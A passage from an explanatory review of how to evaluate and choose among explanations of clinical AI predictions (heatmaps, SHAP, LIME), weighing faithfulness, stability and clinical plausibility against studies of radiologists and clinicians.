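The tight heatmap scores higher on IoU and Dice, but a radiologist who wants to know how far the pneumonia extends may prefer the wide one. If the wide heatmap is brightest in the middle, a higher brightness cut-off could make it look just like the tight one, so the developer should set one cut-off before comparing candidates.

A low score can also reflect what the method computes. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), heatmaps from Ablation CAM matched lesion outlines much better than those from Eigen CAM (both methods are related to Grad-CAM). Eigen CAM extracts the main patterns in the network's feature maps, so its heatmaps give a more general picture of the image.

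The outline may be too narrow. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) notes that radiologists typically look at both the abnormal area and the corresponding normal area, such as the same part of the other lung. A heatmap that highlighted both would score lower for including the healthy side. *Evaluating Explainability* suggests using several levels of expected region, from the exact lesion to indirect signs around it.

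If a network reports a tumour on a healthy scan, there is no tumour to outline, so every heatmap fails a test against human outlines. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human labels in tests of faithfulness partly because people need explanations of incorrect predictions as much as of correct ones.

### Chest X-rays since 2022

A 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* reported that the heatmaps consistently located the abnormalities less well than radiologists did, and that one of the study's leaders said they weren't reliable enough to validate individual decisions. The comparison doesn't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented the network or the network relied on something other than the abnormality.

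Later work mostly studies vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. *XBench* (2025) used the pointing game, Dice and IoU to score seven models that match X-rays to text. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) added a control that the earlier scores lacked. It measured how much each heatmap overlapped the region marked by radiologists, then compared this with the overlap for the same region shifted elsewhere or for a random region. Overlap with the true region was never higher. On 643 films with detailed outlines, no method placed more than 22 per cent of its attribution inside the outlines.

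The same work masked the films patch by patch to find which areas changed the answers. LLaVA-RAD's heatmaps seemed to match the results, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so there was almost no effect for the heatmaps to match. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) similarly found that hiding the regions radiologists had marked often left the models' answers unchanged. A heatmap centred on the lesion would convince a radiologist that such a model had relied on the lesion when it had not.

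### The Hyderabad audit

In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared overlap scores with radiologists' opinions. They audited four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) on three public sets of chest X-rays and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 scored highest on overlap, followed by MedGemma. But two radiologists who judged the heatmaps rated MedGemma higher than MAIRA-2, according to The New Indian Express.

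The researchers think this may be because radiologists look at the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends, so a broader heatmap can be more useful to them. If so, this is again the choice between tight and wide heatmaps, though the researchers offered this interpretation after seeing the result.

The Russian-language report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes a study whose radiologist part covered 124 cases. On typical cases, the models' heatmaps located the disease no better than simple templates showing where it usually occurs. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly followed the individual image only on unusual cases. A heatmap can therefore score well on overlap without containing any information about the patient. Localisation also got worse when the researchers withheld diagnostic information, which suggests to them that the models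 may diagnose first and place the heatmap afterwards.

The audit compares models, which may base their predictions on different features of the film, so it can't show which of several heatmaps for one model and one patient is best. Two radiologists are also too few to settle even the ranking of the models. But someone choosing among candidate heatmaps can still use the template as a baseline. If a candidate matches the radiologist's outline no better than the template does, its overlap score is no reason to choose it.

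### Known risk factors and passages of text

For laboratory values, a guideline or a list of known risk factors replaces the outline. A developer can count how many of the top-ranked inputs are on the list, check that each one moves the risk in the expected direction, or correlate the ranking with an expert's.

These checks often can't distinguish between the candidate explanations. Raised lactate, low blood pressure and raised creatinine are all recognised warning signs, and all three raise the invented patient's risk in both single-ordering runs of SHAP. Both runs pass the first two checks perfectly, even though one ranks lactate first and the other ranks blood pressure first. An expert's ranking would distinguish between them, but it would only reflect which finding the expert considers more important, and the expert has never seen the model's formula.

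A correct explanation can also fail a plausibility check. When a patient is compared with another who has raised lactate, lactate may correctly receive an attribution of zero, which looks wrong against sepsis guidelines. The expected findings therefore have to fit the comparison the explanation makes.

Researchers usually ask a clinician to judge explanations of predictions made from clinical notes. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), a clinician read four 14-word passages from a discharge summary, each taken from a different model's explanation of the same diagnostic code, and marked each as informative or not. This is quick, but one clinician's marks don't show whether another would agree.

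### What clinicians prefer

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, to rate explanations for patients with COVID-19. The models predicted whether each patient needed hospital care or could stay at home. Each clinician rated ten cases, and every case went to one clinician from each specialty. The explanations came from SHAP, AraucanaXAI (which builds a small decision tree around the patient) and a Bayesian network, a separate model that its developers consider explainable by design. The clinicians rated how understandable and how helpful each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 6.

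SHAP was the favourite overall, but preferences differed by specialty. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72 per cent of cases. Emergency physicians preferred it in 44 per cent and AraucanaXAI in 36 per cent. One emergency physician, who thought aloud during the survey, liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. That is a good reason to choose a format for an emergency department, but it has no bearing on whether the tree describes the model correctly.

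The two clinicians who rated the same case often disagreed. The researchers measured this with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. The simple version is

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each accept 80 per cent of explanations, they will agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 76 per cent, kappa is only 0.25. In Pavia, no pair reached a kappa of 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, with any of the three methods. A single clinician's preference among candidate explanations is therefore weak evidence of what colleagues would prefer.

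### Persuasive explanations for wrong advice

Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were wrong. The clinicians still agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions on average, which means they accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

This fits what researchers call the white box paradox, in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust, so that explaining the model does no good or even does harm. But the Pavia study can't show that the explanations were to blame, because nobody saw the predictions without explanations and the clinicians didn't record their own decisions beforehand. The correct predictions also always came first, which may have built trust. Remarks from the two clinicians who thought aloud suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were harder, perhaps borderline.

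Jin and colleagues collected more data in an earlier study, in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours as high or low grade on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they gave their own opinion, saw the AI's prediction with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how well the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't.

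Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible heatmaps make doctors more likely to accept a prediction, and the effect remained after they adjusted for how easy each scan was. But a neurosurgeon who thinks the AI is wrong may rate its heatmap low for that reason, so the rating may partly reflect the doctor's opinion of the prediction. The adjustment doesn't rule this out.

### Collecting ratings with less bias

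Clinicians should begin the rating procedure before they see the prediction. Each of them reads the record or the image, writes down a diagnosis, and lists the findings or regions that a sensible explanation would include, along with any that would be worrying. They do this first because, after seeing a candidate explanation, they could too easily think of a reason why it makes sense. Once they know which comparison the explanation makes, they can adjust their lists, still without seeing any candidates.

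The developer then labels the candidates with random letters, displays them with the same colours and number of entries, and shuffles their order separately for each clinician. *SelfExplain* (2021) used a similar set-up outside medicine, in which 14 judges applied written criteria to compare explanations for 50 excerpts from film reviews, without knowing which model had produced each explanation. Blinding is easier when the candidates come from one method than it was in Pavia, where a clinician could immediately tell SHAP's bars from a decision tree.

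At least three clinicians should rate every candidate explanation independently. This takes a lot of time, and researchers often don't do it. In *RadPRISM* (2026), radiologists rated attention maps for chest X-rays, 100 from each of two test sets, but only one radiologist assessed each case because the task took so long. With one rater per case, nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects a poor map or a strict radiologist. Having more people rate fewer cases would probably be a better use of the same hours.

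It also helps to mix in a few decoys, such as a heatmap from a different patient, the average template, or a second copy of one candidate. If clinicians rate the other patient's heatmap as highly as the real ones, their ratings aren't measuring anything specific to this patient. If they rate the two copies differently, a gap between candidates is meaningful only if it is larger than that difference.

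Finally, the clinicians should rate separately how well an explanation matches their expectations and how useful it is. A heatmap highlighting a scanner mark would score low for matching expectations but high for usefulness to someone deciding whether to ignore the alert.

### The case against choosing the most plausible candidate

Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which is meant to show what is there. Nobody would choose a telescope because its pictures matched what they expected to see. Making the explanation more plausible without changing the model doesn't improve the model.

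Choosing the most plausible explanation does the most damage when the model has a fault. Suppose a portable scanner used mainly for the sickest patients leaves a mark in the corner of its films, and a network has learnt to predict pneumonia from that mark. A faithful heatmap highlights the corner. Now suppose that LIME, because of its random sampling, highlights the lung in one run out of ten. Ten runs then have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one heatmap over the lung, and fifty runs are almost certain to. A developer who shows clinicians the most plausible heatmap will hide the fault, and running LIME more times makes this more likely.

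Clinicians may also fail to notice that a plausible explanation is inaccurate. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on research into how people make sense of events to argue that those who already have a plausible explanation don't look for an accurate one. Its example is a radiologist with a saliency map (heatmap) from a model that relies on spurious correlations.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that a plausibility score can completely fail to reflect how accurately an explanation describes the model. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits, whose weights gave an exact explanation of its predictions. This explanation scored 100 per cent in the pointing game. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner of the image, which contains no part of the digit, added the same large amount to every digit's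 score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent and the explanation was still exact, but the pointing game score fell to zero.

The example is a slightly unfair test of plausibility, because the corner doesn't affect which digit the model predicts, and an explanation of the difference between two scores would leave it out. But the explanation was correct for a single score, and the pointing game penalised it.

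Selecting for plausibility may also produce more convincing explanations of wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to networks that grade brain tumours, and counted an explanation as misleading if it was highly plausible but the network gave the correct grade a low probability. Methods whose heatmaps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading ones. This partly follows from the definition, because a method that makes all heatmaps more plausible also does so for wrong predictions. The methods also differed in faithfulness. Five methods with similar, fairly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five is too few to establish it.

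Their mathematical argument is stronger. They consider a doctor who either accepts the AI's answer or uses her own. Let A be the AI's accuracy, H the doctor's, a₁ the share of correct AI answers that she accepts and a₀ the share of wrong ones. If her own accuracy doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, then

Team accuracy = A·a₁ + H·[1 − A·a₁ − (1 − A)·a₀]

If the plausibility of an explanation is unrelated to whether the AI's answer is correct, a clinician who relies on plausibility will accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. The team's accuracy is then a weighted average of the AI's accuracy (A) and her own (H), so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If A = 0.90, H = 0.80 and she accepts 70 per cent of all answers, the team's accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.90 if she always followed the AI.

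If the doctor accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 0.947, higher than either alone. Suppose the developer now picks the most plausible candidate for every patient, and the doctor then accepts 100 per cent of correct answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.916, because she no longer sees the implausible explanations that helped her catch errors. In practice, cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for doctors too, so the gains from rejecting its answers would probably be smaller than in this example.

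### The case for plausibility

Clinicians can't act on an explanation they don't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) adds that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their context and established ways of reasoning than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm, but warns that such an explanation may be neither faithful nor true.

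Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations are easier to understand but deny that understanding requires plausibility. They imagine a network that recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heatmap over the petals is puzzling on its own, but if a caption names the flowers, a user can see that the network relied on them. Similarly, a caption reading "scanner mark, lower left corner" would make the scanner-mark heatmap clear to a radiologist without making the explanation more plausible.

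Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* that explanations in biomedicine must be faithful, while plausibility is important but not indispensable. This seems about right for choosing among candidates, because a caption or some training can often make a faithful explanation understandable but can't correct an unfaithful one.

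A better argument for judging plausibility is that an implausible explanation can expose a fault. If a normal potassium ranks equally with a raised lactate, a clinician will notice, and the developer may find that the software has used a baseline of zero. If the calculation and baseline are sound, the developer can suspect the model and test the odd-looking input directly. Wang and Wang argue that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between a model and human knowledge, because this lets developers debug the model.

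An explanation doesn't always look implausible when a model relies on a misleading signal. Jin and colleagues cite a test on chest X-rays diagnosed with an enlarged heart, in which only two of six methods were good at revealing a known misleading signal. A plausible explanation is therefore not evidence that the model is sound, though an implausible one is still a reason to investigate.

### What plausibility can decide among candidates

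Clinicians can reasonably choose between explanations that describe the same model behaviour in different forms. For example, two LIME heatmaps might both show that the model relied on the lower left lung, but one divides the image into regions that follow the anatomy and the other into regions that cut across the ribs. If both pass the same faithfulness test, radiologists are the right people to pick the clearer one. They are also the right people to judge whether five findings are too many to show on a screen.

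Clinicians can't settle whether lactate or blood pressure should rank first for the invented patient, because the ranking depends on the model and the reference. If a clinician finds one of the candidate explanations odd, the developer should keep a record of it and find out why before discarding it.

Plausibility ratings can also help to choose the settings for a whole ward, provided the developer collects them for many patients and includes wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly plausibility correlates with the correctness of the prediction, since explanations that look right when the model is right and odd when it is wrong would help doctors decide when to trust it. In their earlier work with 16 methods on brain tumours, the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of sensible words and punctuation would score extremely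 well on this measure without being faithful, so the developer should apply the measure only to settings that have already passed a faithfulness test.

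## Weighing stability, faithfulness and clinical plausibility

A candidate explanation that scores well on one standard often scores badly on another, and there is little research on how people choose when this happens. The closest work concerns disagreement between methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a neural network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Each pair came from two different methods, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on and why.

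The most common reason for choosing an explanation was the method's theory or publication date (33 per cent). Almost as many participants (32 per cent) chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness.

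A method's reputation can't help anyone choose between two SHAP explanations, since both come from the same method. Of the common reasons in the survey, only intuition still applies, so a developer without a rule for choosing will probably pick the explanation that looks right.

Clinicians may not mind much when explanations differ. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them top-three lists from two methods for the same alerts. For one patient, the first method's list began with the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, and the second method's list left it out. The clinicians weren't very concerned about such differences as long as the alerts were accurate. But every alert in the exercise was accurate, whereas on a ward a clinician often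 doesn't know yet whether an alert is right and uses the explanation to help find out.

Clinicians also find it hard to compare explanations for faithfulness. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists compared 50 pairs of explanations, each with one from integrated gradients and one from a new method. The majority preferred one explanation for its reasoning in 43 pairs, but called 42 pairs a tie on faithfulness, even though they could see the underlying analyses. One specialist declared a tie in 45 pairs and another never did. The developer therefore has to measure faithfulness instead of relying on clinicians to judge it.

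### When stability costs faithfulness

If the candidates differ only by chance, more sampling improves both stability and faithfulness, so there is no need to trade one for the other. Each of the two single-ordering SHAP runs for the invented patient has an infidelity of 0.026 when any group of findings may return to normal. The exact SHAP values have an infidelity of 0.013 and are the same every time.

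*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) studied two methods that have a setting for how much they smooth their heatmaps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs, and its setting γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. SmoothGrad averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, and its setting is the amount of noise. Increasing either setting made the heatmaps more stable but less sensitive to which class they were explaining. If a network relies on different regions for pneumonia and heart failure, a method that gives both the same heatmap can't be faithful.

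To measure this, Maess and colleagues put the heatmaps for all classes into one table, with a column for each class, and scale each column to add up to 1. The table's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly it can amplify different patterns in the network's output. Then

Stability = 1/σ₁

Sensitivity = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This kind of stability limits how noisy a heatmap can be, and doesn't come from rerunning the method.

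Suppose an image has four regions and the network chooses between two diagnoses. If both heatmaps give every region 0.25, σ₁ is 0.71 and σ₂ is zero, so stability is 1.41 and sensitivity is 0.71. If each heatmap instead highlights a single, different region, both singular values are 1, stability drops to 1 and sensitivity rises to 1.41. The uniform heatmaps are more stable, but a radiologist would learn nothing from them.

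Maess and colleagues multiply the two measures to look for a setting that does well on both. On everyday photographs, a γ of 0.04 worked best for LRP, though other settings did better on other measures. At 0.005 the heatmaps were noisy, and at 0.3 they hardly distinguished between classes.

| Measure | Best γ for LRP | Best noise level for SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Stability × sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.32 |
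| Deletion test on 5% of the pixels | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (how widely the attribution spreads) | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The experiments used only 100 photographs and 100 handwritten digits, and no medical images. Their numerical results therefore won't carry over to a hospital, though the measures will probably conflict there too.

Some smoothing seems to improve both stability and faithfulness. Gan (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, reports that a median-based method made heatmaps more stable, and also more faithful on a test that itself included noise. This result fits the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the real conflict is between faithfulness at the patient's exact values and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood around them. Smoothing can improve the average while making the explanation less faithful at the patient's exact values, much as widening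 LIME's neighbourhood did for the invented patient.

A developer can also make explanations more stable by changing the question they answer, without making that change obvious. Hwang and colleagues got more stable explanations with K-Means reference rows, but these often differed from explanations based on the full data.

Stability under small changes in the patient's data needs even more care. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual scores for largely ignoring whether the model's output also changed. Such a score may reveal a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method. When the invented patient's lactate falls just below the cut-off, a faithful explanation has to change, and a developer shouldn't count that change against it.

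### Why advice on lowering a risk can't always be stable

A patient with a high risk score may want to know what would lower it. Researchers call a change recourse if the patient can make it and it improves the model's decision enough to matter. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards recourse whenever it exists. They call the method robust if a small change in the patient's data never makes the attributions jump. They prove that, under mild conditions, some continuous model exists for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

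The proof works by a simple idea, which they illustrate with a model that has one input x and outputs x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. Moving right by 2 changes the output by

(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

This is at least 1 when x is −0.75 or more. By symmetry, moving left works when x is 0.75 or less. A person at x = −1 can therefore succeed only by moving left, so the attribution there must be negative, and at x = 1 it must be positive. A continuous attribution must equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, where it gives no direction to someone who could succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad's attribution for this model is 2x, so it fails exactly at x = 0.

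Explanations that name the smallest change that would reverse a prediction have the opposite problem, because their advice always works but isn't robust. Fokkema and colleagues describe a model that rejects everyone inside a circle. If a person near the centre moves slightly to the other side of it, the nearest way out switches to the opposite side of the circle.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the inputs that give an acceptable result form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and the patient can change any input, then the nearest acceptable point is unique and moves smoothly as the patient's data change. Linear models meet the convexity condition when the goal is to be on the right side of a cut-off. Adding a single squared term can be enough to lose the guarantee, so developers can expect the conflict in most models complex enough to need an attribution method.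 The theorem concerns changes in the patient's data, so it doesn't justify an explanation that changes with the random seed.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that when recourse is the goal, it should take priority over robustness. They also suggest listing every option instead of one. For the invented patient, returning lactate and either of the other two findings to normal stops the alert, so the list would contain both pairs.

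### Three candidates under a weighted sum

Suppose a developer has three candidates from one method. The scores are invented, run from 0 to 1, and are better when higher.

| Candidate | Stability | Faithfulness | Clinical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights can make any of the three candidates win.

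| Weights (stability, faithfulness, plausibility) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 | C |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | B |

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, use a sum of this kind, which they call a trust score:

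Trust score = α × stability + β × faithfulness, where α + β = 1

Both weights are 0.5 by default. They suggest a higher α when the audience is non-technical staff, and a higher β when a regulator needs to know what the model did. Their score has no term for plausibility. With the default weights, A and B tie at 0.775 and C comes last at 0.725, but C ranks first if plausibility is added with equal weight. The choice of criteria can therefore matter as much as their weights.

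Their own results show that a summed score can hide a serious fault. They explained predictions of malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records. For one model, SHAP sometimes gave every input an attribution of zero. Adding noise to the data hardly changed its explanations, so stability was 0.978 and the trust score was 0.799, higher than SHAP's trust score of 0.729 for a neural network on the same data.

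The faithfulness half of the score has a more basic problem. Ralinirina and colleagues describe it as high when removing the top inputs noticeably changes the prediction, but their formula is one minus the relative change, so a larger change lowers the score. For the invented patient, it gives 0.875 to an explanation that ranks creatinine first and 0.375 to one that ranks lactate first. Their published scores mostly fall as they remove more inputs, which fits the formula but not the description. Anyone who adopts the rule should use a different faithfulness test.

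Even with sound tests, the scores may not be comparable. A difference of 0.10 in a Jaccard score doesn't correspond to any fixed difference in a clinician's rating. Developers sometimes deal with this by rescaling each standard so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, but this can change which candidate wins even when the explanations and weights stay the same. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, C beats B by 0.76 to 0.73 on the original scores, but B wins by 0.50 to 0.45 after rescaling.

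### Minimum levels

A minimum score, or floor, stops a high score on one standard from making up for a low score on another. If faithfulness must be at least 0.80, only B remains, however plausible C looks.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, propose an order for such requirements, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Their Clinical XAI Guidelines have five parts:

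- **G1, understandability:** clinicians can follow the explanation without technical training.
- **G2, clinical relevance:** it fits the way clinicians reason about a case.
- **G3, truthfulness:** it reflects how the model reached its decision.
- **G4, informative plausibility:** how reasonable it looks helps clinicians notice wrong or biased decisions.
- **G5, computational efficiency:** it arrives quickly enough for the task.

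G1 and G2 determine the form of the explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of findings. The other three apply to the technique that produces it. A technique has to be truthful (G3, which corresponds to faithfulness) before its plausibility (G4) counts, and even then developers shouldn't select it for looking plausible.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on two medical imaging tasks. The methods met G1 and partly met G2 but failed G3 and G4, so they recommended none of them for clinical use. A weighted sum would still have ranked one method first. But the guidelines don't include a separate requirement for stability, so a developer choosing among reruns needs to add one.

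Visani and colleagues designed OptiLIME to look for the most stable explanation that meets a preset minimum faithfulness to the model. If the developer applied that rule to the three candidates, a minimum of 0.60 would select A, 0.65 would select C and 0.80 would select B. No candidate would meet a minimum of 0.90.

A minimum score can be as arbitrary as a weight, but it's easier to justify with evidence from outside the list of candidate explanations. A developer might require the top findings to change the predicted risk by at least 0.10 more than randomly chosen findings do, because clinicians have said that a smaller difference wouldn't affect care. Choosing a faithfulness weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 is much harder to justify.

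### Discarding only candidates beaten on every standard

A more cautious rule discards a candidate only if another one scores higher on all three standards. This rule keeps all three candidates, because A is the most stable, B the most faithful and C the most plausible. It would discard a fourth candidate that scored 0.75 for stability, 0.62 for faithfulness and 0.90 for plausibility, because C scores higher on all three.

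This rule needs neither weights nor a common scale, but it usually leaves several candidates. If the three scores were unrelated, it would keep an average of 3.3 out of five. It can also keep an explanation for its plausibility alone. Compared with A, B and C, a candidate with a plausibility of 0.99 would be kept even if its stability and faithfulness were both 0.10. The rule is useful for shortening a list, but only after the developer has removed candidates that are clearly unfaithful.

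### Reporting each score separately

*Evaluating Explainability*, by four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a scorecard for explanations in medical imaging. The scorecard describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, then reports consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately, without combining the scores. Consistency corresponds to stability and fidelity to faithfulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps medical professionals do the task, which requires a study with them. The researchers state that the framework doesn't represent the agency's policy.

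The framework sets no minimum scores, because different tasks need different ones. Separate scores keep the disagreement visible, so a hospital that cares most about faithfulness can see that C scored only 0.65. Users seem to want such information. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) complained that they hadn't been told how good or reliable the explanations were. Their complaints don't show that a doctor with a deteriorating patient could use three scores. The scorecard is better suited to the people who choose and approve the software.

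The framework keeps the scores separate, but its recommended order for measuring them is consistency, plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and then usefulness, with each measured only if the method passes the one before. This order saves effort because the human studies come last. But it puts plausibility before faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues recommend the reverse.

If every standard has a fixed pass mark, the same candidates pass them all in any order, but the order affects what the developer learns about the others. If the developer checks plausibility first, with a floor of 0.60, B fails before anyone measures its faithfulness, and the developer never learns that it described the model best. The framework recommends evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently because a faithful heatmap can score badly on plausibility, as when the classifier relies on patient information in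 the background of the image.

### Putting faithfulness first

The main argument for putting faithfulness first is that an attribution is a claim about the model, and a wrong claim is still wrong if it is stable or clinically plausible. Jin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation can make a clinician reject a correct prediction because the reasons look absurd, even though only the attribution method was at fault.

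One objection to a faithfulness floor of 0.80 is that faithfulness tests often disagree. B's score of 0.85 might come from a deletion test, and a sufficiency test might favour C. The floor would then apply to a score that depends on the choice of test. Even so, the developer shouldn't fall back on plausibility, which doesn't measure faithfulness.

Stability raises a harder problem, because the developer tests one run and the clinician may see another. If B's stability of 0.70 reflects chance, its faithfulness score of 0.85 may describe an explanation that later runs won't reproduce. The developer should therefore reduce the random variation before testing faithfulness. This supports starting with consistency, as the imaging framework does, when the differences are caused by chance.

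Some research also suggests that faithfulness matters less for certain tasks. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) cites studies in which users benefited more from robustness when reasoning about what would change a prediction, and more from smoothness when looking for bias. It proposes calculating a new explanation with a chosen balance of properties, instead of picking from existing ones. That makes the compromise explicit, but someone still has to choose the balance. A smoother explanation may well help people find a bias if it is still faithful enough to show it.

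On balance, faithfulness should come first, but as a minimum rather than something to maximise. Above that minimum, the differences in faithfulness are often small enough to choose based on the reader's needs. For example, an explanation that scores 0.87 isn't worth choosing over one that scores 0.85 if it is much harder to read.

### Different orders for developers, clinicians and patients

EU law leaves this choice open. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the AI Act doesn't prescribe any explanation method. It requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for users to interpret the output and oversee the system.

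Developers mostly use explanations to find faults, so faithfulness should matter far more to them than stability or clinical plausibility. A developer should start with B and find out why clinicians gave it only 0.50. An explanation that changes suddenly when the data change slightly can also be useful, because it may show where the model behaves strangely.

At the bedside, clinicians have less time and may not open the explanation. One HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would look at it mainly when the prediction conflicted with their own view of the patient. If this is common, clinicians consult explanations when deciding whether to overrule their own judgment, which is when a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could do the most harm. The minimum standard for faithfulness should therefore still apply. After that, the first few entries on the list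 need to be stable, and the explanation needs to be clear.

With a floor of 0.65, C would be a sensible choice for the bedside because it is more stable than B and easier for clinicians to accept. With a floor of 0.80, the developer would have to use B and improve its stability and presentation. The developer should set the floor before seeing which candidate the clinicians like. Rahman and colleagues also found that explanations mattered more to clinicians in complex or unfamiliar situations, and less once they were used to a tool, so the need for detail may change over time.

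For a patient, how to rank the three criteria depends on what the patient is asking. A patient who wants to know why the model gave a high risk needs a faithful explanation in plain language. If the question is what to do about it, the patient needs recourse, meaning changes they could make that would lower the predicted risk. None of the three scores measures recourse, but the developer can test it by altering the inputs the patient could change and running the model again.

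An explanation used to advise a patient must be consistent with medical knowledge, because lowering a predicted risk isn't the same as improving someone's health. A model might predict a higher risk of heart disease for people who take blood pressure tablets because they tend to have high blood pressure. Stopping the tablets would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient. A clinician should reject that advice even though it describes the model accurately.

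Stability comes last here because, as Fokkema and colleagues argue, forcing two similar patients' explanations to match could leave one of them with advice that doesn't work. The easiest option may be losing weight for one patient and stopping smoking for the other. If the clinician instead discusses every option that lowers the predicted risk and makes medical sense, each patient will probably hear about both.

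## Showing several explanations, averaging them or showing none

Ranking explanations makes sense only if one must be chosen. Sometimes two explanations are correct, and a clinician who sees only one will misunderstand the alert.

In the invented model, raised lactate alone is enough to reach the alert level of 0.30, and so are low blood pressure and raised creatinine together. Each is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it triggers the alert but would no longer do so if any finding were removed. Raised lactate and low blood pressure together also trigger the alert, but that set isn't minimal because raised lactate triggers it alone.

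Suppose the screen shows the doctor only that raised lactate is enough to trigger the alert. She repeats the test, the result is normal, and she concludes the alert was false. But with normal lactate the risk is still 0.30, so the alert still fires. If the screen instead shows only blood pressure and creatinine, a doctor who knows that the creatinine has been high for years may dismiss the alert, even though lactate alone would have triggered it.

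The full list also shows what would stop the alert. In a model like this one, where an extra abnormal finding never lowers the risk, the alert stops only when every minimal sufficient set is missing at least one of its findings. Stopping this alert therefore requires a normal lactate and one other normal finding.

### Finding all the sufficient sets

Carter and colleagues developed a method called sufficient input subsets, which finds the sets one at a time. It starts with all the patient's findings and sets them to normal one by one, each time choosing the one that lowers the risk least. For the invented patient, the order is creatinine (leaving a risk of 0.70), blood pressure (0.30), then lactate. The method then restores the findings in reverse order until the alert fires. Lactate alone is enough, so it is the first set. The method then keeps lactate at normal and repeats the search with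 the other findings, which gives blood pressure and creatinine as the second set.

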